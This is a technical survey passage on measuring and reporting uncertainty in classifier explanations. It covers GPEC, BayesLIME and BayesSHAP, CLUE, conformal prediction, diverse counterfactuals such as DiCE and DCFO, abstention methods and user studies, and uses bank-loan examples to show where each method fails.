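To test whether GPEC reflects how complex a classifier is, Hill and colleagues trained simpler and simpler versions of the same models. For tree ensembles, they increased a penalty on the number of leaves per tree. For neural networks, they either increased a penalty on the size of the weights or replaced the units with smoother ones. The table gives the average uncertainty before and after applying the full penalty. For the image datasets, this is the weight penalty.

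| Dataset | GPEC | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 1.573 → 1.158 | 0.097 → 0.095 | 0.037 → 0.037 |
| German Credit | 2.665 → 0.250 | 0.085 → 0.045 | 0.019 → 0.018 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.236 → 0.078 | 2.452 → 0.737 | 0.025 → 0.008 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 0.029 → 0.028 | not tested | not tested |

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP are versions of LIME and SHAP that report intervals. GPEC's score fell by 26% on the census data and 91% on German Credit, but barely changed on CIFAR10. Nearly all the fall on the census data came from the first half of the penalty. The second half lowered the score by 0.019, from 1.177 to 1.158, which is less than the standard error of 0.037.

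On the digits, GPEC's score fell by 67%. BayesLIME's fell by 70% and BayesSHAP's by 68%, although neither of those methods uses the boundary. Hill and colleagues suggest that regularising the network also made the explanations more stable. So the test supports the claim that GPEC is especially sensitive to the boundary on tabular data, but not on the digits. It also does not show whether explanations with high scores are more often wrong, or more likely to change when someone retrains the model.

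A case study on diabetes shows how a doctor might use the scores. The classifier predicted diabetes from 27 features in a survey of 3,329 patients. For five patients with unusually low sodium, BayesLIME gave sodium almost no importance, but the GPEC score showed only moderate certainty about this. Two overnight hospital stays had both high importance and elevated uncertainty. Hill and colleagues suspect that the classifier had overfitted to the few patients with two to four stays, but they did not test this.

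Once trained, GPEC scored 100 census inputs in 0.11 seconds, compared with 140 seconds for BayesSHAP. However, training took 35.7 minutes, nearly all of it spent sampling the boundary. GPEC therefore saves time over BayesSHAP only after about 1,500 inputs, and retraining the classifier means sampling the boundary again. BayesSHAP's 1.4 seconds per input also includes producing the explanation, while GPEC only scores an explanation from another method.

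GPEC's most serious gap appears where the classes overlap. If we add a second feature, unrelated to the class, to the earlier two pairs of normal classes, the best boundary is the same straight line for both pairs, so GPEC gives the same input the same uncertainty. But a typical error moves the boundary eight times as far when the classes overlap, which could easily reverse an input's smallest change.

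GPEC's score may reflect class overlap indirectly, if an overfitted classifier has a jagged boundary where the classes mix. Regularisation then smooths the boundary and lowers the score, even though the classes overlap as much as before. On German Credit, changing only the classifier lowered the score by 91%.

### Intervals for LIME and SHAP

LIME and the sampling version of SHAP use randomly altered copies of the input, so two runs can give different weights. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, add intervals to the weights. Their BayesLIME and BayesSHAP assume that the classifier's output y on an altered copy z is

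y = φ·z + ε

where φ is the list of feature weights and ε is the error of the linear fit. The error has a normal distribution with variance σ²/π(z), where π(z) is larger for the copies that count more in the fit. For LIME, these are the copies closer to the input.

Standard Bayesian formulas then give a probability distribution for the feature weights. Its average equals the ordinary LIME or SHAP answer when both are computed from the same copies and proximity weights. Its spread gives a 95% interval for each feature's weight. In an example from the COMPAS data on defendants, the intervals overlapped after 100 copies, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. After 2,000 copies, being female clearly mattered most.

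The intervals also show how many more copies a user needs. To shrink a 95% interval to ±W, the required total is about

4s² / (π̄(W/1.96)²)

where s² is the average squared error of the fit so far and π̄ is the average proximity. With s² = 0.05 and π̄ = 0.5, an interval of ±0.05 takes about 615 copies, and one of ±0.025 takes four times as many. For images of the digit 4, the estimated number ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the precision required. Slack and colleagues also found that choosing the copies whose outputs the linear model was least sure of produced a stable fit after a few hundred classifier runs, compared with over 1,000 for random copies.

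The intervals were tested by computing them from 100 copies and checking whether they contained the weights computed from 10,000 copies. BayesLIME's 95% intervals did so 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the dataset or image class, and BayesSHAP's did so 87.9% to 98.4% of the time. These results are good, but the test treats the weights from a longer run of the same method as the true ones. It shows that the intervals predict what further sampling would give, but it doesn't test whether a linear model suits the classifier.

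For example, take the score f(x) = x² at x = 0, with copies spread evenly between −1 and 1 and equal proximity weights. The best linear weight without a constant term is zero, because the rises on the two sides cancel. The 95% interval around this weight is about ±0.15 with 100 copies and about ±0.015 with 10,000. As the number of copies grows, a user would become more certain that x has no effect, although moving x in either direction raises the score.

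In this example, the warning comes from the error term ε, whose standard deviation stays at about 0.45 however many copies the method uses. Slack and colleagues prove that with unlimited copies, the uncertainty in the weights falls to zero, while the error term approaches the linear model's misfit. Users therefore need to see the error term as well as the intervals. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that the method can still fail when the boundary is strongly curved.

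Neither the intervals nor the error term measures how much the explanation would change if the classifier were retrained, because every copy goes through the same classifier. A bank could report very narrow intervals for one classifier, retrain it the next day, and get narrow intervals around quite different weights.

### Explaining several models

A direct way to measure the effect of retraining is to train several classifiers, explain the same decision with each, and report how much the explanations differ. When each explanation is a smallest change, a useful report would include the range of changes to each feature and the share of classifiers for which the smallest change increases that feature.

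This spread captures the difference that GPEC misses. For the input at 0.1 in the example with two normal classes, the recommended change would be a fall for about 98% of the trained classifiers if the classes were well separated. If they overlapped, it would be a fall for about 60% and a rise for 40%. The average change would be a fall of 0.1 in both cases, but the standard deviation would be 0.05 with well-separated classes and 0.4 with overlapping ones.

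Reporting only the average recommendation can mislead. The bank in the earlier example approves a loan if either income or savings reaches 1. For an applicant at (0.5, 0.5), the recommended change might be 0.5 more income under half the classifiers and 0.5 more savings under the other half. The average is 0.25 more of each, which takes her to (0.75, 0.75), where the bank still refuses her.

The meaning of an uncertainty estimate also depends on which part of the system is retrained. CXPlain, a 2019 method that Hill and colleagues used for comparison, trains a separate model to produce feature weights and retrains that model on resampled data. The classifier stays the same, so the spread of the weights measures the explaining model's uncertainty. On Hill and colleagues' simplified tree ensembles, CXPlain's average uncertainty did not consistently decline.

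The spread across a set of classifiers reflects only the kinds of retraining that produced them. In the experiments described earlier, a counterfactual could stay valid under nearly all small parameter adjustments and still fail after most retrainings from a new random start. The spread can also be small where the classes overlap, because with enough data every classifier will put the boundary in nearly the same place.

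Another limit is that training ten classifiers takes about ten times as long as training one, and the standard deviation estimated from them is still typically off by about a quarter.

### Explaining why the classifier is unsure

In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) warn that an uncertain prediction may be wrong because of accidents of training, such as the network's random starting point. They argue that these accidents disproportionately affect an explanation of that prediction, so they propose explaining the classifier's uncertainty instead of its label when it is uncertain. Their method, CLUE, looks for a small change to the input that would make the classifier certain.

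Bayesian neural networks average the predictions of many plausible sets of weights. The entropy of the averaged prediction measures its uncertainty, and is zero when the prediction is certain and highest when all labels are equally likely. This entropy has an aleatoric and an epistemic part, and the epistemic part grows as inputs get further from the training data.

Simply following the gradient of the entropy leads to the same problem as with ordinary adversarial examples. On a handwritten digit, it produced speckle that made the network certain without making the digit any clearer. CLUE therefore searches through a generative model, which turns a short code z into a realistic input x(z). It minimises

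H(x(z)) + d(x(z), x₀)

where H is the entropy and d is a weighted distance from the original input x₀, usually Manhattan distance. The search begins at the code for x₀ and takes at most 35 steps. Starting from slightly different codes can give several answers. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates (2021)* extends the method to look deliberately for a varied set within a fixed distance of the original code.

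Antorán and colleagues tested whether the changes addressed real uncertainty by creating artificial data from another generative model, so that they knew the class probabilities. They scored each method from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) on how much real uncertainty it removed and how little it changed the input. For aleatoric uncertainty on digits, CLUE scored 0.27, a method that replaces selected features scored 0.50, and the gradient method scored 0.68. On law-school data with only four features, the replacement method did better, scoring 0.51 compared with 0.64 for CLUE.

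They also ran a user study. Participants saw one case on which the network was uncertain and a similar case on which it was certain, then predicted whether the network would be certain on a third. Those who saw CLUE's examples were right 82% of the time, compared with 62% for examples chosen by people, 62% for examples chosen at random, and 53% for the gradient method. Each method had only ten participants, all graduate students in machine learning, so it is unclear how much CLUE would help a loan applicant.

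The changes CLUE produces also depend on its generative model. When that model was too simple to reproduce the original digits, the changes included details unrelated to the network's uncertainty. More capable generative models reduced this problem.

Where the classes overlap heavily, there may be no small change that makes the classifier confident. In the example with overlapping normal classes, an input at 0.1 would have to rise by 4.3 to give the label a probability of 90%. This lowers the entropy by only 0.37, so the move is worthwhile only if the penalty on distance is below about 0.09 per unit. A fall of 4.5 would make the classifier equally certain of the other label, so two opposite changes are almost equally good answers for CLUE. CLUE can show which features make a label uncertain, but it does not measure how uncertain its own explanation is.

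### What conformal prediction can guarantee

Several recent methods use conformal prediction, which turns a model's outputs into intervals or sets of labels with a guaranteed success rate. *ConfEviSurrogate* (2025), which calibrates a model's prediction intervals, states the usual guarantee that, over repeated draws from the same source, the interval contains the true outcome with at least a chosen probability. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the data's distribution, but its meaning depends on what counts as the true outcome.

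Suppose a bank wants to know how far FIMAP's perturbation lengths are from the exact minimum for its forest. It could run both FIMAP and an exact solver on 200 new applicants, calculate the difference in length for each, and use the 191st smallest difference as its margin of error. If the next applicant comes from the same population, that applicant's difference is equally likely to take any of the 201 places when ranked with the other 200. The chance that it falls within the margin is at least 191/201, or about 95%.

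This guarantee about FIMAP would hold only on average over applicants. If 4% of applicants were in a region where the classes overlap, the margin could be wrong for everyone in that region without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also wouldn't cover what happens after retraining, and it would cover the direction of the change only if the bank repeated the procedure with angles.

Guarantees about labels can mislead in a similar way. In the example with overlapping normal classes, suppose the bank knows the class probabilities and wants sets of labels that contain the true one 90% of the time. The standard procedure gives both labels to the 68% of inputs closest to the boundary and a single label to the other 32%. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so all the errors fall among the single labels, 31% of which are wrong.

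This matters for any search that accepts a counterfactual only if its conformal set contains the desired label and no other. Here the applicant would have to go past the boundary at 0 to about 1.03. Despite the 90% guarantee, an applicant at 1.03 has only a 63% chance of belonging to the desired class. A counterfactual is also the result of a search, not a random draw like the cases used for calibration, so the usual guarantee does not automatically apply to it. Calibrating separately within each region can help with the gap between 90% and 63%, but requires enough cases in every region.

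Researchers have combined conformal prediction with explanations in several ways, and the guarantee covers something different in each:

- *CONFEX* and *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals* (2025) apply it to counterfactuals. A coverage guarantee of the usual kind would concern the outcome at the altered input. It would not show that the change is the smallest, or that the applicant's real chances would improve if she made it.
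- *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) divides the uncertainty of a conformal interval among the features. The coverage guarantee applies to the interval for the prediction, not to the share that each feature receives.
- Other studies, which the same paper reviews, put conformal intervals around the feature weights themselves. These intervals can guarantee agreement only with whatever weights the researchers used for calibration, so if those come from a longer run of SHAP, the intervals inherit any fault in SHAP.

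None of these methods measures everything that could make an explanation unreliable. Some warn about the explanation, and others about the classifier or the data:

| Method | Uncertainty measured | Uncertainty missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation length | How close the input is to this classifier's boundary | Whether the direction is stable, and how far retraining would move the boundary |
| GPEC | How complicated the nearby boundary is, and how noisy the explanation method is | A smooth boundary that retraining could move, and actual disagreement between neighbouring explanations |
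| BayesLIME and BayesSHAP | Sampling error in the feature weights, with a separate term for the misfit of the linear model | The effects of retraining and class overlap |
| Spread over several classifiers | How much the explanation varies with the kinds of retraining tried | Other kinds of retraining, and class overlap on which all the classifiers agree |
| CLUE | Which features make the classifier unsure of the label | Doubt about CLUE's own answer, including errors from the generative model |
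| Conformal intervals and sets | How often, on average, they contain the quantity used for calibration | Errors concentrated in one region, and faults in that quantity itself |

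## Is it better to give several answers, or none?

Suppose a bank trains ten classifiers on its past loans. For six of them, the smallest change that would get a refused applicant approved is to earn more, and for the other four it is to save more. The bank now knows that its advice is uncertain, but it still has to write her a letter. It could list both changes, but a list is harder to read and reveals more about the classifier. It could look for one change that would get her approved by all ten, but that change would be harder for her to make. Or it could admit that it has no reliable advice, which would leave her with a refusal that she can't act on.

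### Reporting every useful change

No method that gives a single answer can both always be useful and vary smoothly from one input to the next. Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting the set of all useful directions, or at least many of them. They call this "preliminary thoughts" and give no algorithm, but their example shows how it could work. In it, a person whose score is f(x) = x² wants to raise that score by at least 2 and can move x by at most 2. At x = 0, any move of 1.41 to 2 in either direction is useful. At x = 0.1, the useful moves are 1.52 to 2 to the left and 1.32 to 2 to the right. The set of useful moves hardly changes as x passes zero, although the smallest one switches from left to right.

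The Hausdorff distance makes this precise. For every member of either set, we find the distance to the nearest member of the other set, then take the largest of these distances. For the sets at x = 0 and x = 0.1, it is about 0.1.

A set of answers can still change abruptly. At x = 0.5, the only useful move to the left is the full 2 units, and just beyond 0.5 there is none, so the Hausdorff distance between neighbouring sets jumps to about 3. Fokkema and colleagues claim only that sets make smoothness easier to achieve, and this example supports that claim. The jump is also less harmful than a reversal, because people on both sides of 0.5 learn that moving right works.

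The same would be true of a bank that reported every route at most 10% longer than the shortest. If the bank approves anyone whose income or savings reaches 1, an applicant at (0.54, 0.5) and her neighbour at (0.55, 0.5) would get different letters that don't contradict each other. The applicant would learn that she could add 0.46 to her income or 0.50 to her savings. Her neighbour would be told only about income, because the 0.50 she would need in savings is 11% more than the 0.45 she would need in income.

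### A few answers that differ

A set with infinitely many members doesn't fit in a letter, so most methods look for a handful of answers that are close to the input but far from one another. The best known is DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, designed for any differentiable classifier. The original version searches by gradient descent for k altered inputs c₁ to c_k that together minimise

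(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term penalises answers that miss the desired label y, and the second penalises distance from the original input x. The third rewards diversity, measured by det(K), the determinant of a matrix K with the entry 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)) for each pair of answers. For two answers a distance D apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if the answers are identical, 0.56 at D = 0.5 and 0.94 at D = 3.

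Suppose an applicant at (0.8, 0.2) needs either 0.2 more income or 0.8 more savings. DiCE averages the changes over the features, so if both features vary equally among applicants, the two answers are 0.1 and 0.4 away from her and 0.5 away from each other. Reporting both, instead of the first one twice, raises the average distance from 0.1 to 0.25 and the diversity from 0 to 0.56. This lowers the total that DiCE minimizes if λ₂, the weight on diversity, is more than about 0.27 times λ₁, the weight on distance.

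The diversity term can also reward unnecessary changes. "Add 0.2 to income" and "add 0.2 to income and 0.2 to savings" have a diversity of 0.17, although the extra savings aren't needed to flip the label. If only one small change flips the label, adding an unnecessary change to it may be the smallest adjustment that makes the answers differ. Mothilal and colleagues recognise that diversity can lead to needlessly large changes, and they edit the answers after the search so that fewer features change.

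DiCE's answers also tend to lie past the decision boundary, because the first term reaches zero only when the classifier gives the desired label a probability of at least 73%. In tests on four datasets about bail, income and credit, its answers were substantially more diverse than those of earlier methods. Mothilal and colleagues also tested how well someone could infer the nearby boundary from the answers. They used no human participants, but trained a simple classifier on the answers to stand in for a user who draws sensible conclusions. It did about as well as LIME. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) still uses DiCE's definition of a diverse set.

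Another way to get different answers is to divide the input space into regions and accept at most one answer from each. *DCFO* (Amico, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Local Outlier Factor, a standard score for unusual data points. The score compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' are. It is about 1 for an ordinary point, and a common threshold for an outlier is 1.5. The score can jump when a moving point acquires a new nearest neighbour, so a gradient search does not work.

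DCFO therefore puts two positions in the same region only if they have the same nearest neighbours and those neighbours also have the same nearest neighbours. The score is smooth almost everywhere inside a region, so a gradient search works there. After finding the first answer, the program returns to other regions it came across and looks for one answer in each.

On 50 datasets, DCFO found a valid change for every outlier. Baycon, a general-purpose method, found one for 84% of outliers on average, and moving the outlier to the nearest ordinary point worked 88% of the time. When the researchers held a random selection of features fixed, the success rates fell to 87% for DCFO and 73% for Baycon. With ten answers per outlier, DCFO also ranked first on DiCE's measure of diversity. But a method that failed to produce several answers scored zero, so the ranking partly reflects how often each method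 found answers at all. Answers from separate regions can also give nearly the same advice, because they can lie just on either side of a border.

DCFO explains only this outlier score. The same approach would suit a tree ensemble, because the ensemble's thresholds already divide the feature space into boxes.

### Keeping only answers that nothing beats

Counterfactual methods often disagree, and their answers can be pooled to give a list. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes an approach that collects the answers from several methods and discards any answer if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining answers form the Pareto front. If there are too many to read, the program combines the best value found on each criterion into a hypothetical ideal answer, then reports the remaining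 answer closest to it.

For the first bank, whose score is three points per thousand of income minus four per thousand of debt, the pool might contain three changes:

| Change | Euclidean distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|
| £5,400 more income and £7,200 less debt | 9 | 2 |
| £11,250 less debt | 11.25 | 1 |
| £15,000 more income | 15 | 1 |

The filter removes the third change because the second is better by its criteria. But an applicant who can't repay her debt early and has been offered a better-paid job needs the third change. The filter is safe only if its criteria include what she can do, which the bank may not know.

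The ideal answer here would have a distance of 9 and change one feature. Stefanowski notes that choosing the survivor closest to this ideal does not require asking users for their preferences. The calculation still includes a preference, because it has to put distance and the number of features on a common scale. If the program divides each criterion by its range among the two survivors, they are equally close to the ideal. If it divides by the range in the original pool, it selects paying off debt, because that range includes a rejected answer that nobody will see. In tests on several datasets, the selected answers were competitive with those of the best single methods.

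Giving the applicant several changes doesn't protect her if the bank retrains its classifier, because they all come from the current one. If the next classifier has a higher threshold, all three changes in the table will fail. The list shows her that she has a choice, but she can't tell from it whether any of the changes will still work in a year.

### One change that satisfies many classifiers

Equally good classifiers can disagree about explanations as well as labels, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) treats both as forms of the same problem. The bank can deal with this by looking for a change that every plausible classifier would accept. For a list of classifiers with scores f₁, f₂ and so on, the search becomes

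minimise ‖p‖ subject to fⱼ(x + p) ≥ m for every classifier j

where each score is positive on the approval side and m is a safety margin. Like any other added requirement, an extra classifier can lengthen the smallest change but never shorten it.

The extra length needed to satisfy every classifier depends on how much they disagree. For the applicant whom the first bank's two classifiers both refuse, each classifier has a different smallest change, of length 9. She can satisfy both by raising her income and cutting her debt by about £6,430 each, a change of length 9.09, only 1% more. If she also wants to clear each threshold by five points, the length rises to 10.1.

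If two straight boundaries are the same distance d away, the shortest change that crosses both has length d/cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the smallest changes that cross each one. The angle is 16 degrees for the two bank classifiers. At 90 degrees, the change that crosses both would be 41% longer than either smallest change, and at 120 degrees it would be twice as long. If the two smallest changes pointed in exactly opposite directions, no change would cross both boundaries.

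Class overlap increases the change needed to keep the desired label after retraining, because the boundary moves further between retrainings. In the example with two normal classes, an applicant who wanted to satisfy 95% of retrained classifiers would have to go 0.08 past the average boundary if the classes were well separated and 0.66 if they overlapped. At 0.66, her true chance of belonging to the desired class would still be only 58%.

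Recent experiments mostly measure how many retrained or altered models still give the desired label after the change, and the results described earlier varied widely between datasets. Much depends on whether the list of classifiers resembles the ones the bank will use, which is hard to know in advance.

*Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of explanations for models that predict actions in driving, proposes as future work a "consensus explanation" made of the features that are most consistently important across equally good models. This would not ensure that a change that flips one model's label also flips another's. Income and debt both matter in the bank's two classifiers, yet the change that flips the first one's label does not flip the second's.

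### Declining to explain

Chapman-Rounds and colleagues suggest that users manually examine inputs with unusually short perturbations, which is a mild form of abstention. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) formalize abstention in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*. Their system calculates a quality score φ for each explanation. If φ is below a threshold τ, the system withholds both the explanation and the prediction, and a person makes the decision. Otherwise, the user receives both.

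Stradiotti and colleagues' method, REX, learns the score from explanations that people have marked as good or bad. For each explanation, it receives the feature weights and two automatic measurements. Faithfulness tests whether the features with large weights affect the prediction, and stability measures how far the explanations of one prediction can conflict. Stradiotti and colleagues suggest two ways to set the rejection threshold τ on past cases. It can reject as many cases as the available staff can handle, or a share equal to the share of bad explanations in the training data.

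They tested REX on feature attributions, not on smallest changes. The table shows how often each score ranks a good explanation above a bad one; guessing would achieve 0.5. The confidence column uses the classifier's certainty about its label instead of a score for the explanation.

| Data | REX | Classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer surgery | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Sleep stages | 0.77 | 0.24 |
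| Census incomes | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Football shots, rated by people | 0.64 | 0.46 |

On the sleep data, the explanations were usually worse where the classifier was more confident. This casts doubt on methods, such as FIMAP, that use closeness to the boundary as a warning about the explanation, although nobody has run the same test on FIMAP's perturbations.

The first three results make REX look better than it is, because its inputs included the faithfulness and stability measurements used to define a bad explanation. An explanation counted as bad if it was among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable, or if a simulated expert found it implausible. In the more realistic football test, Stradiotti and colleagues recruited 175 people to rate explanations of a model that estimates the chance of scoring from a shot, and kept the ratings of 149. Each of the 1,050 explanations had five ratings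 before the researchers removed the explanations on which raters disagreed too much.

Rejecting the explanations with the lowest scores helps little when the ranking accuracy is 0.64. Suppose 20 of every 100 explanations are bad, the system rejects the 20 with the lowest scores, and the scores of good and bad explanations follow normal distributions of equal width. About 13 or 14 of the rejected explanations would be good, and the share of bad ones among those users see would fall only from 20% to 17%. With an accuracy of 0.94, it would fall to about 6%.

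Judging explanations by people's approval can also hide evidence of unfairness. On some of the datasets, Stradiotti and colleagues used fairness to decide which features should be irrelevant, and explanations that gave such features large weights could count as implausible. If a classifier uses race, a faithful explanation would show this, and REX might withhold the explanation for that reason. A person would then review the prediction, which is sensible, but the applicant would never see the evidence.

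### Declining to classify

Refusing to give a label is an older idea, and it concerns doubt about the case rather than the explanation. Stradiotti and colleagues distinguish two reasons for refusing: the labels may be hard to tell apart for that input, for example because the classes overlap, or the input may be unlike anything in the training data.

Suppose a classifier has the true class probabilities in the example with two normally distributed classes, and gives a label only when one class has a probability of at least 75%. It would give no label in about 3% of cases when the classes are well separated and about 97% when they overlap heavily. This rule avoids poorly supported labels, but a bank that followed it with heavily overlapping classes would need people to make nearly all its decisions.

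A system that declines to classify an input can also give a reason for declining. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* mentions earlier work that does this with counterfactuals. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) covers linear models with two thresholds, which accept high scores, refuse low ones and pass those in between to someone else. Like the logic-based methods described earlier, its method looks for feature values that guarantee the outcome, and it finds the smallest such set. For a refusal, it starts with the highest score that any input could reach. It then fixes features at their actual values, beginning with the one that lowers this maximum most, until the maximum falls below the refusal threshold. If the first bank refused everyone with 25 points or fewer, an income of £5,000 would be a complete explanation, because such an applicant could score at most 15 even without debt.

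The bank could instead keep its refusal but not explain it. For example, it could suggest a smallest change only if at least 90% of retrained classifiers agree on the direction of that change. In the example with two normal classes, 98% of the classifiers agreed when the classes were well separated and 60% when they overlapped, so the bank would give advice only in the first case. But an applicant refused without advice would have neither the loan nor a reason, which is hard to reconcile with the right to an explanation in EU law. The bank could at least tell her that equally good versions of its classifier give different results for her, which might persuade someone to look at her case again.

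### What people do with the answers

Researchers rarely test such choices on users, though reports differ on how rarely. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) cites a survey of 100 studies of counterfactual methods, of which 21% included users and 7% used them to compare methods. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, put the share with any user evaluation at 7%.

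Röber and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that compare a single answer with a range. Their 236 participants estimated house prices with help from an AI system. One group saw only the system's prediction, while the others also saw feature weights, a single counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual, which gives a lower and an upper bound for each feature. (The abstract describes the design as within-subjects, but the results compare separate groups.)

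People who saw intervals made significantly smaller errors than those who saw no explanation (regression coefficient −0.164). The reductions for single counterfactuals (−0.123, p = 0.079) and feature weights (−0.097, p = 0.163) were not significant. Intervals therefore helped a little, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. This leaves open whether intervals helped more than single counterfactuals, despite the abstract's claim that the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations".

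In a second task, participants predicted the system's output, and no explanation made a significant difference. In a third, they chose between the system's estimate and their own. Those who had seen intervals chose the system's more often than the control group did, but the effect disappeared when three of the ten features were hidden. People generally made larger errors when they relied on their own estimates, so trusting the system was usually wise here. The result doesn't show that intervals would help anyone notice a bad prediction.

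There is better evidence that the smallest change often isn't the one people want. In a pilot study with 20 crowd workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people's preferred counterfactual matched the one chosen by distance in only 63.81% of cases. After a two-day study in which 41 people faced realistic credit applications, the researchers built a model of individual preferences that predicted the choices with 84.37% accuracy. Both samples are small, but the results support offering alternatives or asking applicants what they find hard to change.

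Other studies don't settle how many answers to give. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated 12 counterfactuals each, but the study presented each one as a separate explanation. *Comparables XAI* (2026) mentions an earlier study that showed several counterfactuals on comparison cards, but gives no sample size or effect.

The studies of stated uncertainty concern AI advice in general, and their results are not encouraging. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 208 participants that compared an explanation of the AI system's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, and no explanation. Participants' average confidence in their own decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively. Neither their confidence nor their self-reported reliance on the system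 differed significantly across the three conditions. They did respond to the system's certainty, and were more confident when it was high.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews a similar study, in which hedged wording made people less confident in AI answers and less likely to accept them, without making their decisions more accurate. In another study it reviews, explanations helped people accept correct recommendations but not reject incorrect ones. A vague warning on a loan letter might likewise make applicants distrust good and bad advice equally.

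None of these experiments compares a single smallest change, a list of alternatives and a warning for the same decision. The argument for giving several answers is therefore based mostly on the geometry of the decision boundary and on differences between people's circumstances. There is little evidence yet that a list leads to better decisions.

### Letting the applicant ask

So far, the bank has chosen what to report. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that someone contesting a decision needs several counterfactuals and should be able to choose them herself. Unlike someone seeking recourse, she wants to overturn a past decision, and she needs enough evidence of a possible error to trigger a review.

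That evidence often concerns a feature she can't change, so advice on what to do next will leave it out. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a rejected applicant called Kenji would have been hired with one more year of experience, and this is the smallest change that flips the decision. But he would also have been hired if he were white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the fact about race even if some distance measure makes that the larger change.

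Checking each protected feature separately isn't enough. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, and accept her if both were. With two yes-or-no features there are three combinations to check, with five there are 31, and with ten there are 1,023. Even if none of these changes flips the label, the model may still discriminate by using a substitute for race, such as a postcode.

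Other grounds for complaint depend on facts that only the applicant knows. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan called Yaojun but would not if he ate meat. The general pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. No automatic method would identify the change in diet as the counterfactual he needed.

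They therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. This would also make it harder for a bank to cherry-pick an explanation. Some errors have better remedies. If the bank has recorded the wrong debt, for example, showing the applicant her file is quicker and more reliable than any number of counterfactuals.

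The limit on questions is meant to protect privacy. Someone who can query a model freely may be able to reconstruct it or infer sensitive information from its answers, and the known protections work only if the number of queries is limited. But the limit might also rule out the question that would have exposed the error. Huang and Grote think the balance should depend on what is at stake, and they acknowledge that case workers cost money and that some applicants could use the answers to game the system.

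Answers to such questions may reveal less than the explanations that banks could already be sending. An exact smallest Euclidean change ends on the boundary and meets it at a right angle, so if the classifier is linear and the change has no limits, a single letter reveals the whole boundary. Anyone who learns that the first bank's applicant needs £5,400 more income and £7,200 less debt can work out who else the bank would approve. A yes-or-no answer to a question the applicant chooses reveals far less, since ten such answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities.

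European law does not settle who chooses which change in a person's data an explanation should describe. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires safeguards that include the right to contest an automated decision. The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling refers to a variation in the person's data, and a lender might try to satisfy it by choosing to describe a change in income. But an applicant who wants to contest the decision because she suspects that her age counted against her would need to know what happens when her age varies.
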